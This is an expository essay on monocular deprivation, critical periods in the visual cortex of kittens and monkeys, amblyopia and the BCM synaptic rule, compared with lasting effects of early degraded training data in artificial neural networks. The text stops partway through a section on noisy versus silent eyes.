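# Monocular Deprivation, the Critical Period in Visual Cortex, and the Analogy with Artificial Neural Networks

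## What is being compared: two eyes and a cortex, training data and a network

When one eye of a young kitten stays closed for some weeks, most cells in its visual cortex stop responding to that eye, and the eye's sight may never fully recover after it reopens. Three months of closure in an adult cat had no such effect on the cortex, but Mitchell and Maurer (2022) point out in *Critical Periods in Vision Revisited* that the first evidence for this came from a single adult animal. Since 2017, machine-learning researchers have described something similar in artificial neural networks, which can end up less accurate if they are first trained on degraded images, even when clean images follow. The two effects may share a cause, or they may only produce curves of the same shape.

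In their kitten experiments of the 1960s, the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel used monocular deprivation, which means blocking patterned vision in one eye, usually by sewing the lids shut, while the other eye sees normally. Some light still passes through the closed lids, so the retina receives a very dim image with little spatial detail. According to Mitchell and Maurer, the loss of pattern is what harms the kitten's cortex. Researchers in both neuroscience and machine learning call a temporary degradation of input like this a "deficit", whether it comes from a sewn eyelid or from blurred training pictures.

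### From the eyes to the cortex

The output cells of the retina send their fibres towards the brain through the optic nerve. In primates, fibres from the half of each retina nearer the nose cross to the opposite side of the brain at a junction called the optic chiasm, while fibres from the half nearer the temple stay on their own side. Because the lens inverts the image, each side of the brain receives what both eyes see of the opposite half of the scene.

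The fibres end in the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay station in the thalamus, deep in the brain. Here, fibres from the two eyes still run to separate layers, each with its own map of visual space, and the maps are aligned. The separation is not perfect. *Neural circuits for binocular vision* (Cang, Fu and Tanabe, 2023) cites recordings in which about 3% of LGN cells in monkeys, and 2 to 10% in cats, fired in response to either eye alone, and in which the second eye dampened or boosted the response of many more.

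The signals travel from the LGN to the primary visual cortex (V1), a folded sheet a few millimetres thick with six layers, and arrive mainly in layer 4. In cats and monkeys, the nerve endings carrying signals from the two eyes still occupy separate, alternating patches there, so most cells in the part of layer 4 that receives them respond to only one eye. Above and below layer 4, signals from both eyes converge on single cells, as *Decoding of columnar-level organization across cortical depth using BOLD- and CBV-fMRI* (Haenelt, Chaimow and colleagues, 2026) describes for the human brain. This is the first stage at which many cells receive signals from both eyes, and so the first at which a cell can come to favour one eye at the expense of the other.

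This pathway is more lopsided in mice, which most laboratories now use to study the molecules involved. Their eyes point sideways, and only 3 to 5% of the fibres from each retina stay on their own side of the brain. The visual cortex on each side therefore responds much more strongly to the opposite eye, even before any deprivation.

### The seven groups and the columns

Ocular dominance is the degree to which one eye rather than the other drives a cortical cell. To measure it, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) lowered a fine electrode into a cat's cortex, found the pattern of light that best excited a cell through one eye, and then tried the same pattern at the matching spot in the other eye. They sorted the cells into seven groups by ocular dominance. The "contralateral" eye is the one on the opposite side of the head from the recording, and the "ipsilateral" eye is the one on the same side.

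| Group | What the cell responds to |
|---|---|
| 1 | Contralateral eye only |
| 2 | Contralateral eye much more than ipsilateral |
| 3 | Contralateral eye slightly more |
| 4 | Both eyes about equally |
| 5 | Ipsilateral eye slightly more |
| 6 | Ipsilateral eye much more |
| 7 | Ipsilateral eye only |

In cats with normal vision, both eyes influenced 84% of the cells. Of the 223 cells that Hubel and Wiesel sorted, 106 favoured the contralateral eye, 62 favoured the ipsilateral eye and 55 fell in group 4. This uneven distribution is the baseline for later experiments. If deprivation has an effect, the distribution shifts towards the open eye.

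The scale is cruder than it looks in the histograms. A person assigned each cell to a group by listening to it fire, and Hubel and Wiesel called the assignments "to some extent arbitrary", though they doubted that many cells were off by more than one group. Groups 2 and 6 also include cells that never fire when only the weaker eye sees the pattern but respond differently when both eyes see it together. An experimenter who tests only one eye at a time will count those cells as belonging to a single eye.

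Newer studies often replace the groups with a continuous index, typically the difference between a cell's responses to the two eyes divided by their sum. The index is more objective, but setting a threshold for what counts as a response introduces another error. Cang and colleagues give the example of 100 cells that all respond to both eyes, and a test that misses a real response 20% of the time. The test will detect both responses in only 64 of the cells (0.8 × 0.8), miss both in 4, and make the other 32 appear to respond to only one eye. For this reason, percentages of "binocular" cells from different laboratories are hard to compare.

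Unlike a group, an ocular dominance column is a patch of cortex, running down through the layers, in which most cells prefer the same eye. Hubel and Wiesel had only hints of such patches in 1962. In 23 of 34 recordings that caught two or three neighbouring cells at once, the neighbours belonged to the same group, and they guessed that such cells were arranged in nests, very narrow columns or thin layers. According to the history *The life of the cortical column*, they later considered whether the columns in monkeys formed a checkerboard or parallel slabs, and used a silver stain that marks dying nerve fibres and their endings to decide.

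In macaques, cells that prefer the same eye are grouped in stripes called ocular dominance columns. Takahata (2024), in *Development of ocular dominance columns across rodents and other species*, reports that these are about 400 micrometres wide and clearest in layer 4, while human columns are about a millimetre wide. Mice were thought to have none, and Cang and colleagues still held that view in 2023. But Goltstein, Laubender and colleagues (2025), in *A column-like organization for ocular dominance in mouse visual cortex*, mapped thousands of cells in each of nine mice and found small clusters that preferred the ipsilateral eye, extending from layer 4 into the layers above and below.

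Nobody is sure what columns are for. An early idea was that they serve depth perception, but some squirrel monkeys lack them, and researchers found cells that code depth in the one squirrel monkey they tested, though they did not check whether it had columns. The columns matter less than the cells for the comparison with networks, because a cell can shift its preference from one eye to the other whether or not its neighbours form a column.

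### Amblyopia

Amblyopia, or "lazy eye", is the human condition behind much of this research. It is poor vision through an eye that is optically sound or corrected with glasses, and it develops because the two eyes supplied unbalanced input in childhood. The better eye is called the fellow eye. EyeWiki, the American Academy of Ophthalmology's online reference, lists the main causes: strabismus, a misalignment of the eyes; refractive error, often a difference in focus between the eyes that blurs one image; and deprivation, in which something such as a cataract or a drooping lid blocks the view. Sewing a kitten's eyelid shut imitates the deprivation form most closely.

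A reasonable current figure for the prevalence of amblyopia in children worldwide is a little under 1.5%, though estimates vary with the population examined and the diagnostic criteria. Cheloni and Barrett (2026), in *Binocular Vision Anomalies*, put most estimates between 2% and 5% but note that recent systematic reviews found lower rates of 1.44% and 1.36%. *The Global Prevalence of Amblyopia in Children* pooled 97 studies to reach the 1.36% figure, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.27 to 1.46%. *Factors Associated with Amblyopia Among the Elderly in the CA Medicare Population* gives estimates of 2.9% for Europe and 0.7% for Africa. Prevalence also falls with age in places where doctors screen for the condition and treat it.

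### Critical and sensitive periods

Long before anyone recorded from a cat's visual cortex, doctors suspected that amblyopia had to be treated by a certain age. In a 1929 book on strabismus, Claude Worth described 1,729 children with amblyopia and reported that treatment was "seldom successful" after the age of seven. Mitchell and Maurer identify that remark as the source of the belief that human vision has a critical period that ends permanently.

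Knudsen (2004), in *Sensitive Periods in the Development of the Brain and Behavior*, distinguishes two terms that people often use interchangeably. A sensitive period is any limited stretch of development in which experience has an unusually strong effect on the brain. A critical period is a sensitive period whose effects cannot be undone by later normal experience. Knudsen's example of a critical period is the one for the balance between the eyes in V1. Barn owls, by contrast, have a sensitive period that is not critical, during which they learn to match sounds to places. If an experimenter distorts a young owl's hearing or vision, the owl acquires a skewed map of auditory space. It can still acquire a normal map as an adult if its senses are back to normal and its surroundings are rich enough.

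This distinction is harder to apply in practice than to state. Calling an effect irreversible means only that nothing the experimenters tried reversed it in the time they allowed. It also depends on what they measured, because an animal may recover much of its eyesight while its cortical cells stay abnormal. Mitchell and Maurer therefore treat the period when deprivation can cause damage and the period when an intervention can repair it as separate, each with its own timing. A looser definition is more useful for a comparison with machines. Under it, a critical period is a limited time early in life or training when a temporary deficit has lasting effects, and how long they last is left to measurement.

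### How a network learns

An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units arranged in layers, and its depth is the number of layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function to the next layer. A network that sorts images takes in the brightness values of the pixels and gives a probability for each category. Everything it has learned is in the weights, which start as random numbers.

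Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For sorting images the usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. A network that spreads its bets evenly over ten categories has a loss of about 2.3; at 90% on the right answer the loss is about 0.1. Gradient descent is the method for bringing the loss down. For each weight *w*, the computer works out the slope of the loss *L*, meaning how much *L* would rise if *w* rose slightly, and then moves the weight the other way:

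*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

The factor *η* is the learning rate. If the slope is 2, a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the weight by 0.2, and a learning rate of 0.001 lowers it by 0.002.

Many experiments on early deficits use CIFAR-10, a public set of 60,000 colour photographs in ten categories, including cats, frogs, ships and trucks. Each picture is 32 pixels on a side. Researchers train the network on 50,000 of them and test its accuracy on the other 10,000, which are not used to set the weights. The computer usually adjusts the weights once per small batch of training images. With batches of 128, one pass through the training set, called an epoch, takes 391 adjustments. Researchers measure the network's age in epochs, and a full training run on CIFAR-10 often lasts one or two hundred of them.

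Engineers usually lower the learning rate during training, so that large early steps find a roughly good set of weights and smaller later ones refine it. If the rate shrinks by 3% per epoch, after 100 epochs it is below 5% of its starting value, and the same slope moves a weight proportionally less. A network trained this way becomes harder to change with age because of the schedule. An experimenter who finds that late deficits do little harm therefore has to rule out the schedule as the cause before comparing the result to a critical period.

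Plasticity, the capacity to change with new input, is ambiguous because it can refer to synapses (the connections between nerve cells), to a network's weights or to performance. Weights can change a lot while accuracy stays the same.

An ordinary image network has one input, so blurring all its training pictures is more like fogging both of a kitten's eyes than closing one. A closer match to monocular deprivation uses a network with two pathways, separate chains of layers that each process one input before the two combine. The experimenter degrades one input and leaves the other intact.

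### Three claims the analogy can make

The most modest claim is that both systems show the same pattern, in which an early deficit causes lasting harm and the same deficit later causes little or none. To test this, the experimenter has to impose an equal deficit at several ages and then allow a fair chance of recovery. Showing only that deprived kittens or networks do worse than normal ones would not establish a critical period.

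A stronger claim is that the same cause produces the pattern in both systems. Similar curves are weak evidence for that, because many things, such as wet concrete, get harder to change with time. The usual biological explanations involve inputs from two eyes competing for the same cells, and inhibitory circuits that mature on a schedule. A standard image network has neither, so a shared cause would have to be more abstract. One candidate is Knudsen's hypothesis that early experience makes certain patterns of connection so stable that later learning can only work within them. Knudsen draws this as a ball resting in a valley, and machine-learning researchers similarly draw the loss as a landscape that training descends. But the height of the loss landscape is a quantity they can compute, while Knudsen's valley is a metaphor for stability, so the resemblance between the drawings is not evidence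 of a shared cause. Better evidence would come from changing the suspected cause in each system and seeing whether the critical period moves.

A further claim is that treatments for amblyopic children can guide the training of networks, or the other way round. Some advice, such as correcting the input early, is sensible wherever early deficits last, whatever the reason. Advice about restoring the ability to learn late in life or training depends much more on the cause, because one has to know what is preventing the system from changing. A fair test of the claim is whether someone who knew only the kitten results would choose a better training schedule than someone who had never heard of them.

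These claims need to be checked separately against each animal and network experiment, because a result can support the pattern without providing evidence about the cause, and the same advice can work in both systems for unrelated reasons.

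## Closing one eye in kittens and monkeys

Children born with a cataract, a clouding of the lens, often see poorly for life even after a surgeon has removed it and glasses have corrected the focus. In his 1981 Nobel lecture, *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment*, Wiesel recalled that this observation had influenced the first deprivation experiments. Animals raised in the dark had similar trouble seeing, but raising kittens in total darkness was difficult, so Hubel and Wiesel sewed the kittens' eyelids shut instead. They expected this to work because cells in the visual cortex respond to contours but barely to changes in the brightness of diffuse light. At first they closed only one eye so that the other could serve as a control. This was lucky because closing one eye turned out to disturb the cortex more than closing both.

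Estimates of how much light a closed lid blocks differ widely. Wiesel put the loss in monkeys at a factor of three, whereas Mitchell and Maurer cite several log units (factors of ten). The amount depends on the lid's thickness and colour, so a sewn eyelid may not block the same amount of light in every species, or even in one animal as it grows.

### The 1963 experiment

Wiesel and Hubel published their first recordings from the cortex of deprived kittens in 1963. They had sewn the kittens' right eyes shut just before the eyes would have opened naturally, and kept them closed for up to three months. According to *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), they had no clear hypothesis about what this would do to the cortex. *Pioneers of cortical plasticity* (Constantine-Paton, 2008) lists the 1963 paper among six that first identified a critical period in the visual pathway.

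The kittens were blind through the reopened eye, although the eye itself looked healthy. In the follow-up experiments reported in *Extent of Recovery from the Effects of Visual Deprivation in Kittens* (Wiesel and Hubel, 1965), the cornea was clear, the back of the eye looked normal and the pupils still reacted to light. In the cortex, however, very few cells responded to the deprived eye after early closure, whereas both eyes influence 84% of cells in a normal cat. Kratz and Spear (1976) later studied six kittens that had one eye closed until they were four to eight months old, and found that the deprived eye drove between 0 and 10% of cells.

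The control was a single adult cat, whose ocular dominance did not shift. If it had shifted as much as the kittens' did, the experiment would have shown only that disuse weakens a pathway at any age. Better evidence about adults came three decades later, when Daw and colleagues closed one eye for three months in four twelve-month-old cats. Mitchell and Maurer report that this produced no statistically significant shift in ocular dominance.

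### When a kitten is vulnerable

In their 1970 timing study, Hubel and Wiesel closed one eye in fifteen kittens at various ages, for three days to four months. Kittens became vulnerable quite abruptly at about three weeks of age and remained highly vulnerable until between six and eight weeks. This vulnerability then declined and was gone by the end of the third month. At the peak, in the fourth and fifth weeks, three or four days of closure were enough to sharply reduce the number of cells that responded to both eyes.

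There is more evidence for when this period starts than for when it ends. Mitchell and Maurer traced the three-month limit to a single animal, which had one eye shut for three months starting at four months old. Hubel and Wiesel recorded from it 16 months later, after a long time with both eyes open, so its cortex could have shifted toward the open eye and then recovered.

There was also a problem with the design. Closures of different lengths at different ages make it hard to separate the effect of age from the effect of duration. Olson and Freeman (1980) removed this difficulty by closing one eye for 10 to 12 days in each of 14 kittens, starting at a range of ages, and using four normal kittens as the baseline. Mitchell and Maurer plot the results as an index:

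deprivation effect = (*P* − *N*) / (100 − *N*)

Here *P* is the percentage of cells that favour the open eye in a deprived kitten, and *N* is the percentage that favour the same eye in normal animals. The index is 0 if closure has changed nothing and 1 if every cell favours the open eye. For example, in Hubel and Wiesel's 1962 study of normal cats, about 28% of cells favoured the eye on the same side as the recording. If a deprived kitten had that eye open and 90% of its cells favoured it, the index would be (90 − 28) / (100 − 28), or 0.86.

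Plotting the index against the age at which closure began gives a curve of sensitivity. Mitchell and Maurer place the peak at about four weeks. The length of the closures limits how precisely the curve can show sensitivity at a given age, since a kitten whose eye is closed at three weeks is nearly five weeks old when the eye is reopened.

Longer closures had effects well after three months of age. Jones and colleagues (1984) closed one eye for four weeks and still found V1 susceptible in kittens aged 35 weeks. When Cynader and colleagues (1980) closed one eye for three months, the open eye dominated 56% of cells if the closure began at four months of age and 42% if it began at ten months. The figure in Hubel and Wiesel's normal cats was 28%, though the comparison is rough because the laboratories differed. Daw and colleagues found a shift after closures that began at eight to nine months,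 though not in layer 4. Vulnerability in cats therefore seems to fade slowly and end at around one year. The evidence for the later part of this decline comes from groups of only four to six animals.

The end of the critical period also depends on what the experimenter measures. In an earlier experiment, Daw and colleagues let kittens see movement in one direction through one eye, then switched both the direction and the eye. Most cells ended up favouring the eye that had been open last but the direction that the kitten had seen first. The cortex could no longer change its preferred direction at an age when it could still change its preferred eye. Jones and colleagues found that a higher visual area became resistant to eye closure after 18 weeks, long before V1 did in the same cats.

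The abrupt start at three weeks is now disputed too. Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025), in *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, argue that vision shapes the cortex from the moment the eyes open, and that ocular dominance scores miss the early effects. At eye opening, the opposite eye drives nearly all of the responses, and responses to the same-side eye develop later. If an experimenter closes the opposite eye during the first week, responses to it mature fairly normally, but responses to the same-side eye fail to strengthen, even though that eye sees normally. The balance between the eyes then looks like that of any immature cortex, so a score that only compares the eyes shows no effect. Much of the evidence comes from mice, but it weakens the case for an early period when closure is harmless.

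### Closures at four ages in monkeys

Hubel and Wiesel soon repeated the closures in rhesus macaques, whose visual system is closer to a human's. With Simon LeVay, they also studied the anatomy by injecting a radioactive amino acid into one eye. Nerve cells carried it through the LGN, the relay between eye and cortex, to nerve endings in layer 4 of the cortex. Two weeks later, photographs of thin slices of cortex showed the injected eye's endings as bright bands, with dark gaps where the other eye's endings lay. In a normal monkey, the bands and gaps are equally wide.

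Wiesel compared closures that began at four ages. The cells in the table lie outside the part of layer 4 that receives the input.

| Age at closure | Length of closure | Eye preference of cortical cells | Input bands in layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 18 months | Nearly all respond only to the open eye | Open eye's bands greatly widened, merging in places |
| 10 weeks | 4 months | Strong shift to the open eye, but less than at 2 weeks | Moderately widened |
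| 1 year | 1 year | Moderate shift | No change |
| 6 years | 18 months | No obvious shift | No change |

Closures at any age up to about six weeks produced an equally severe shift. Susceptibility then declined and disappeared at one and a half to two years. Older monkeys needed longer closures to show an effect. One monkey had an eye closed for only 12 days, from the eighth day of life, and its cortex looked much as it would have after months of deprivation. Later in the first year, a marked change took several weeks of closure, and in the second year any change at all took months. In another monkey, whose eye was shut only from day 21 to day 30, most cells still failed to respond to that eye after four years with both eyes open, although a squint that developed in the meantime may have hindered recovery.

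These experiments share the weakness of the first kitten study, because the closures varied in length and the data for one year and six years each come from one monkey. Harwerth and colleagues (1986) kept the length constant, closing one eye for 18 months in 11 macaques of different ages, and then used behavioural tests to measure the finest stripes each eye could see. Mitchell and Maurer report that acuity differed about a hundredfold between the eyes if closure began by five months of age, but only sixfold if it began at six months and very little if it began after one year. Some vision may have returned during the long testing, so these figures could understate how long monkeys remain vulnerable.

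Closing one eye at one year of age still shifted the eye preferences of cells above and below layer 4, but it no longer changed the bands formed by the incoming fibres. Wiesel inferred that these later shifts come from changes further along the visual pathway, in connections between cortical cells. By adulthood, closing an eye no longer shifted the cells' preferences either.

### Where the damage lies

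Sewing a monkey's eyelids shut makes the eye short-sighted by 5 to 12 dioptres in a year, enough to blur everything beyond arm's length. But this blur cannot explain why the eye is blind or why cortical cells do not respond to it.

In the LGN, the last stop before the cortex, cells in the layers that serve the closed eye are smaller than normal. But Wiesel reported that in monkeys these cells are present in normal numbers, respond briskly when light enters the reopened eye, and have normal receptive fields (the patch of the scene, and the arrangement of light within it, that excites a cell). If the LGN cells work but the cortical cells no longer respond to them, the fault should lie mainly in the connections between the two.

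The smaller LGN cells fit this account. The more the closed eye's bands in layer 4 had shrunk, the smaller its LGN cells were compared with the open eye's, with a correlation of 0.91. One explanation is that the cells shrank because of the change in cortex, since a cell with fewer endings to maintain needs a smaller body.

A few cortical cells in the 1965 experiments support the same conclusion. Wiesel and Hubel reopened a kitten's deprived eye, closed the other, and recorded from the cortex three months later. Eight cells responded abnormally to the eye closed first. Through that eye they responded to a line at any angle and tired quickly, but through the other eye they had a precise preferred angle and showed little fatigue. If the cells themselves had been damaged, they would have responded badly through both eyes.

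Two findings suggest that the damage may extend beyond these connections. In mice, LGN cells also shift towards the open eye, and Cang and colleagues cite experiments in which this happened largely regardless of whether the cortex was active. Mitchell and Maurer describe a cat that had one eye closed early and then had V1 and the neighbouring visual area surgically removed at four months. If V1 had been the only site of damage, removing it should have made the two eyes about equal. Instead, the normal eye lost a little less than half of its acuity, while the deprived eye seemed blind at first and recovered slowly and poorly, as it does in deprived cats with an intact cortex. This was one animal, but it suggests that closure also harms the pathways that support sight without V1.

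### Taken over or silenced

A cortical cell that responds only to the open eye may have gained input from that eye or may only have lost input from the closed one. The kitten recordings do not distinguish well between these possibilities. Most cells in a normal cat respond to both eyes, so if the closed eye's input had merely vanished, those cells would still have responded to the open eye, and at most 16% of cells would have responded to neither. Wiesel and Hubel noted that about 10% of cells responded to neither eye after a monocular closure. This does not show that the open eye had gained input to the rest.

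The input layer of the monkey's cortex, layer 4, offers a better test of whether cells fall silent or switch eyes, because most cells there normally respond to only one eye. If the closed eye's input were simply lost, about half the layer would stop responding. According to Hendrickson, Movshon and colleagues (1987), the open eye's fibres instead come to occupy 60 to 90% of it. When Wiesel and Hubel moved an electrode sideways through the cortex of a deprived monkey, they found long runs of cells that responded to the open eye, separated by only small patches that were unresponsive or still responded to the closed eye. Cells above and below layer 4 take their input from it, so Wiesel concluded that most of them had switched to the open eye rather than fallen silent.

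Individual nerve fibres show how the expansion can happen. In a 17-day-old kitten, a single fibre from the LGN branches evenly over a disc of cortex more than two millimetres wide, an area that will later be divided between the two eyes. In a normal adult, the branches form patches separated by a gap where the other eye's input lies. A fibre carrying the open eye's input in a deprived cat had no such gap. Its branches apparently filled cortex from which they would normally have withdrawn, while the closed eye's fibres lost more branches than usual.

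The open eye's fibres must also grow new branches into areas they did not already occupy, because a failure to withdraw cannot fully explain why its bands expand. Wiesel and colleagues found that the bands in monkeys finish separating at four to six weeks of age, yet closing one eye at about that time still made the open eye's bands expand. Later work by Horton and Hocking (1996), which Mitchell and Maurer cite, found that the bands are already fully separate at birth. If that is right, new growth accounts for even more of the expansion in monkeys.

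*Against cortical reorganisation* disputes the idea of a takeover. It argues that most cells in V1 receive some input from both eyes from the start, so closure could shift their preference just by strengthening existing inputs, and that the sharp borders on published maps come partly from assigning each spot one of two colours. This is a fair reading of the kitten recordings, where most cells were binocular to begin with. It fits the monkey's layer 4 less well, because the areas occupied by the incoming fibres there visibly change.

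The closed eye keeps some of its connections to the cortex. In five kittens that had had one eye shut since early life, Kratz and Spear removed the normal eye at four to five months and recorded from the visual cortex the same day. The deprived eye drove 29 to 39% of cells, compared with at most 10% in kittens that kept both eyes. New fibres could hardly have grown within hours, so some of the old connections must have survived but been unable to make the cells fire until the normal eye was removed. Most of the responses were crude, and only 12% of the responding cells were selective for both the angle and the direction of a moving line.

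### Wiring that exists before sight

Newborn monkeys that have never seen a contour already have cortical cells that prefer lines at particular angles, and many of those cells respond to both eyes. Kittens are less mature. Their eyes open in the second week, and their cortical cells respond weakly or erratically until they are three or four weeks old. Even so, Blakemore, Van Sluyters and Movshon (1976) noted that both kittens and monkeys without visual experience have cells grouped by the eye that drives them more strongly. The bands in layer 4 also separate in a monkey raised in the dark, although Wiesel thought that cats need vision for theirs to develop normally.

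Closing a kitten's eye therefore damages existing connections that would have given that eye a share of the cortex, as well as stopping the kitten from learning to use it. Wiesel and Hubel called the result "a severe deterioration of innate cortical connections". Connections that have finished developing are vulnerable too. The way cat cells combine signals from the two eyes reaches its adult form at three to four weeks, but closing one eye can still disrupt it at ten months. An artificial network that starts from random weights has no comparable wiring to lose, so a deficit in its first epoch can interfere only with what it is about to learn.

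The innate wiring is incomplete, and Gorzek and Trachtenberg think the early experiments led researchers to underrate what vision adds. In their account, responses to the opposite eye develop mostly without vision, while responses to the same-side eye need it. As the same-side responses improve, cells that responded to one eye begin to respond to both, and cells whose two inputs match poorly lose one of them. Over weeks, this process produces a set of cells with the same precise preferences through either eye, which the animal uses to judge depth. Closing an eye interrupts the process. Ocular dominance is a poor measure of the loss, because a cell that seems to respond to only one eye can still be normally sensitive to depth.

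## Why closing one eye does more damage than closing both

Most cells in a kitten's visual cortex still respond to light after months with both eyes closed, even though hardly any respond to a closed eye when only that eye has been shut for months. If a closed eye lost its place in the cortex simply through lack of use, hardly any cells should respond after both are closed. In *Comparison of the effects of unilateral and bilateral eye closure*, Wiesel and Hubel (1965) recorded from 139 cells in kittens that had spent their first three months with both eyes shut, and 73% of the cells responded. They reported in a companion paper that 41% of all the cells responded normally, 32% responded but had no preferred line angle, and 27% did not respond.

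These kittens still saw very badly. One lived for 14 months with an eye reopened and never learned to find its way around by sight. The claim that closing one eye does more damage than closing both is therefore about how many cortical cells a closed eye can drive, not how well the animal sees through that eye.

Wiesel and Hubel explained the difference by competition. *Visual development in cats* (Sherman, 1972) describes their account, in which fibres carrying the two eyes' signals compete for synaptic sites on each cortical cell and reach a balance in normal development. If one eye is closed, the open eye's synapses take over the sites, and the closed eye's synapses stop growing or wither. If both are closed, neither has an advantage, so the balance remains even though both inputs are poor.

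Wiesel described an experiment that reproduced the effects of closing one eye and of closing both in a single monkey's cortex. The experimenters closed the monkey's right eye at 12 days and kept the animal in the dark, except for 57 hours in which its left eye saw only vertical stripes. Cells that prefer near-vertical lines therefore received useful input from only the open eye, while cells that prefer near-horizontal lines received none from either. Most of the 27 near-vertical cells responded only to the open eye, but many of the 48 near-horizontal cells responded only to the closed one. Disuse does not easily explain why the closed eye lost most of the cells that the stripes excited but kept a share of the others, since it was equally unused in both cases.

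### Two working eyes that disagree

Disuse cannot explain the effects of a squint, because both eyes still see patterns, though they point at different places. Wiesel and colleagues cut an eye muscle in four monkeys aged three to five weeks, turning one eye inwards. A year or more later, three of the monkeys had normal acuity in each eye but could not fuse the two images. Almost none of their cortical cells responded to both eyes. About half responded to each eye alone, and the cells were arranged in the usual columns. The fourth monkey had poor acuity in the turned eye and fewer cells responding to it, much like a child whose squint has led to amblyopia. Hubel and Wiesel had earlier found the same loss of binocular cells in kittens with a squint and in kittens that wore a cover over each eye in turn.

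Neither eye was stronger overall in the first three monkeys, so competition based only on total activity would not have put either eye at a disadvantage, and timing must matter too. Wiesel suggested that a synapse survives if the cell is firing while that synapse is active. In normal vision, signals from the eye that drives a cell less strongly arrive at the same time as signals from the other eye, so they coincide with the cell's firing. In an animal with a squint, they often arrive when the cell isn't firing.

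Timing may also explain an awkward result from monkeys with both eyes closed. After four weeks of closure from birth, their cells responded briskly and had precise preferred angles, but few responded to both eyes. Wiesel and Hubel saw no obvious loss of binocular cells in kittens, though other laboratories found fewer than normal. Longer closures in monkeys left many cells sluggish or unresponsive, so disuse, or something like it, does some harm by itself.

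### Damaging the open eye to protect the closed one

If the open eye causes the damage to the closed eye's pathway, that pathway should escape damage in the parts of the visual field that the open eye cannot see. A cat's eye sees out to about 100 degrees on its own side but only about 45 degrees across the midline, so only one eye sees the strip at each edge of the visual field. In cats that had grown up with one eye closed, Sherman found that the deprived eye could guide behaviour only within its own strip. The LGN cells serving that strip had grown to normal size.

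But the edge of the visual field could be hardier for some unrelated reason, so in 1972 Ray Guillery made an artificial strip near the centre. He closed one eye in kittens and destroyed a small patch of retina in the other, so that the open eye sent no input from one part of the central visual field. In the LGN, the closed eye's cells for that part reached normal size, while their neighbours shrank as usual.

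Cell size is only an indirect sign of function. Sherman, Guillery and colleagues (*Behavioral, electrophysiological and morphological studies of binocular competition*, 1974) repeated the lesion, tested the cats' sight and recorded from the cortex. The cats turned towards objects that only the deprived eye could see, provided the objects appeared in the part of the visual field that matched the lesion. Cortical cells serving that part also responded to the deprived eye. The closed eye received no more light there than elsewhere, so the lesion in the other eye must explain the difference.

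### A rule for a single synapse

Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro (1982), in *Theory for the development of neuron selectivity*, wrote down a rule, now known as the BCM rule, from which this kind of competition follows. Their starting point was Donald Hebb's proposal of 1949 that a synapse strengthens when its input helps to fire the cell. Hebb's rule needs a partner that says when synapses weaken, because otherwise they all grow to their limit. Gunther Stent had suggested in 1973 that a synapse weakens if it stays silent while other inputs fire the cell. Bienenstock and colleagues proposed instead that an active synapse weakens whenever the cell's response is feeble:

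change in *m* = *φ*(*c*) · *d* − *ε* · *m*

Here *m* is the strength of the synapse and *d* is the activity of its input, measured from the resting level, so it can be negative. The cell's response *c* is the sum of *m* · *d* over all its inputs. The last term is a slow decay, usually small enough to ignore. The function *φ* is zero when the cell does not respond, negative for responses below a threshold *θ*, and positive above it. One simple function with this shape is *φ* = *c* · (*c* − *θ*).

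The threshold slides with the cell's own average response *a*, taken over a period long enough to include many different images:

*θ* = *a* · (*a* / *c*₀)ᵖ

The constants *c*₀ and *p* are positive. If both are 1, the threshold is *a*². An average response of 2 puts the threshold at 4, so most responses fall below it and weaken. An average of 0.5 puts the threshold at 0.25, so most responses exceed it and grow. An earlier version of the theory had a fixed threshold, and a cell whose responses all fell below it could stop responding altogether.

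This rule makes cells selective. Suppose a cell receives two patterns equally often. It settles at a response of 4 to one and 0 to the other, because its average response is then 2, its threshold is 4, and *φ* is zero for both responses. The patterns compete for the cell even though the synapses do not compete directly with each other.

After one eye closes, the open eye still supplies patterns, but the closed eye supplies only noise. Suppose a cell has settled with a threshold of 4, and the closed eye has one remaining synapse with a strength of 0.1. The table shows how the first term of the rule changes that synapse, in arbitrary units, when the noise is one unit above or below the resting level.

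| Open eye's pattern | Noise *d* | Response *c* | *φ* | Change in closed eye's synapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not preferred | +1 | 0.1 | −0.39 | −0.39 |
| Not preferred | −1 | −0.1 | +0.41 | −0.41 |
| Preferred | +1 | 4.1 | +0.41 | +0.41 |
| Preferred | −1 | 3.9 | −0.39 | +0.39 |

The closed eye's synapse strengthens when the open eye sees the pattern the cell responds to, and weakens when the open eye sees any other pattern. With only two equally common patterns, gains and losses would cancel, but a real eye sees lines at many angles. If there are ten equally common patterns and the cell responds to one, losses outnumber gains nine to one, and the synapse shrinks towards zero.

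A selective cell should therefore lose more of its input from the closed eye than an unselective one. Bienenstock and colleagues cited two experiments in which cells with a preferred angle had indeed become more monocular after a brief period of one-eyed vision. In another experiment, by Josef Rauschecker and Wolf Singer, the open eye saw only a narrow range of patterns, and the cells kept more of their input from the closed eye than usual. Neither result would be expected from the general idea that the stronger eye displaces the weaker one.

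With both eyes closed, no pattern drives the cell strongly. Its average response falls towards zero and the threshold falls with it, until *φ* is roughly *c*². The change in a synapse is then *c*² · *d*, which is positive as often as it is negative when *d* is noise. Synapses from both eyes therefore drift up and down at random, and neither eye's synapses consistently become stronger than the other's. The cell loses its preferred angle but on average remains responsive to both eyes.

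That is the outcome for complete darkness. Bienenstock and colleagues modelled sewn lids differently, as a uniform glow that brightens and dims independently in each eye, and most of the simulated cells that started with no connections ended up responding to only one eye. By symmetry, each eye should still get about half of these cells. The rule therefore predicts no overall shift toward one eye in either case, but its prediction about binocular cells depends on how one models the light coming through an eyelid. This makes it harder to treat the monkeys' missing binocular cells, or the kittens' surviving ones, as evidence for or against the rule.

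### A noisy eye loses more than a silent one

The rule differs from both disuse and Stent's proposal in what it predicts for an eye that sends no signals at all. In that case, *d* is zero, so the first term of the equation is also zero, and the eye's synapses should change only through the slow decay. If disuse were the cause, a silent eye's synapses should weaken at least as much as those of an eye that is merely covered. On Stent's account, they should weaken every time the other eye fires the cell.

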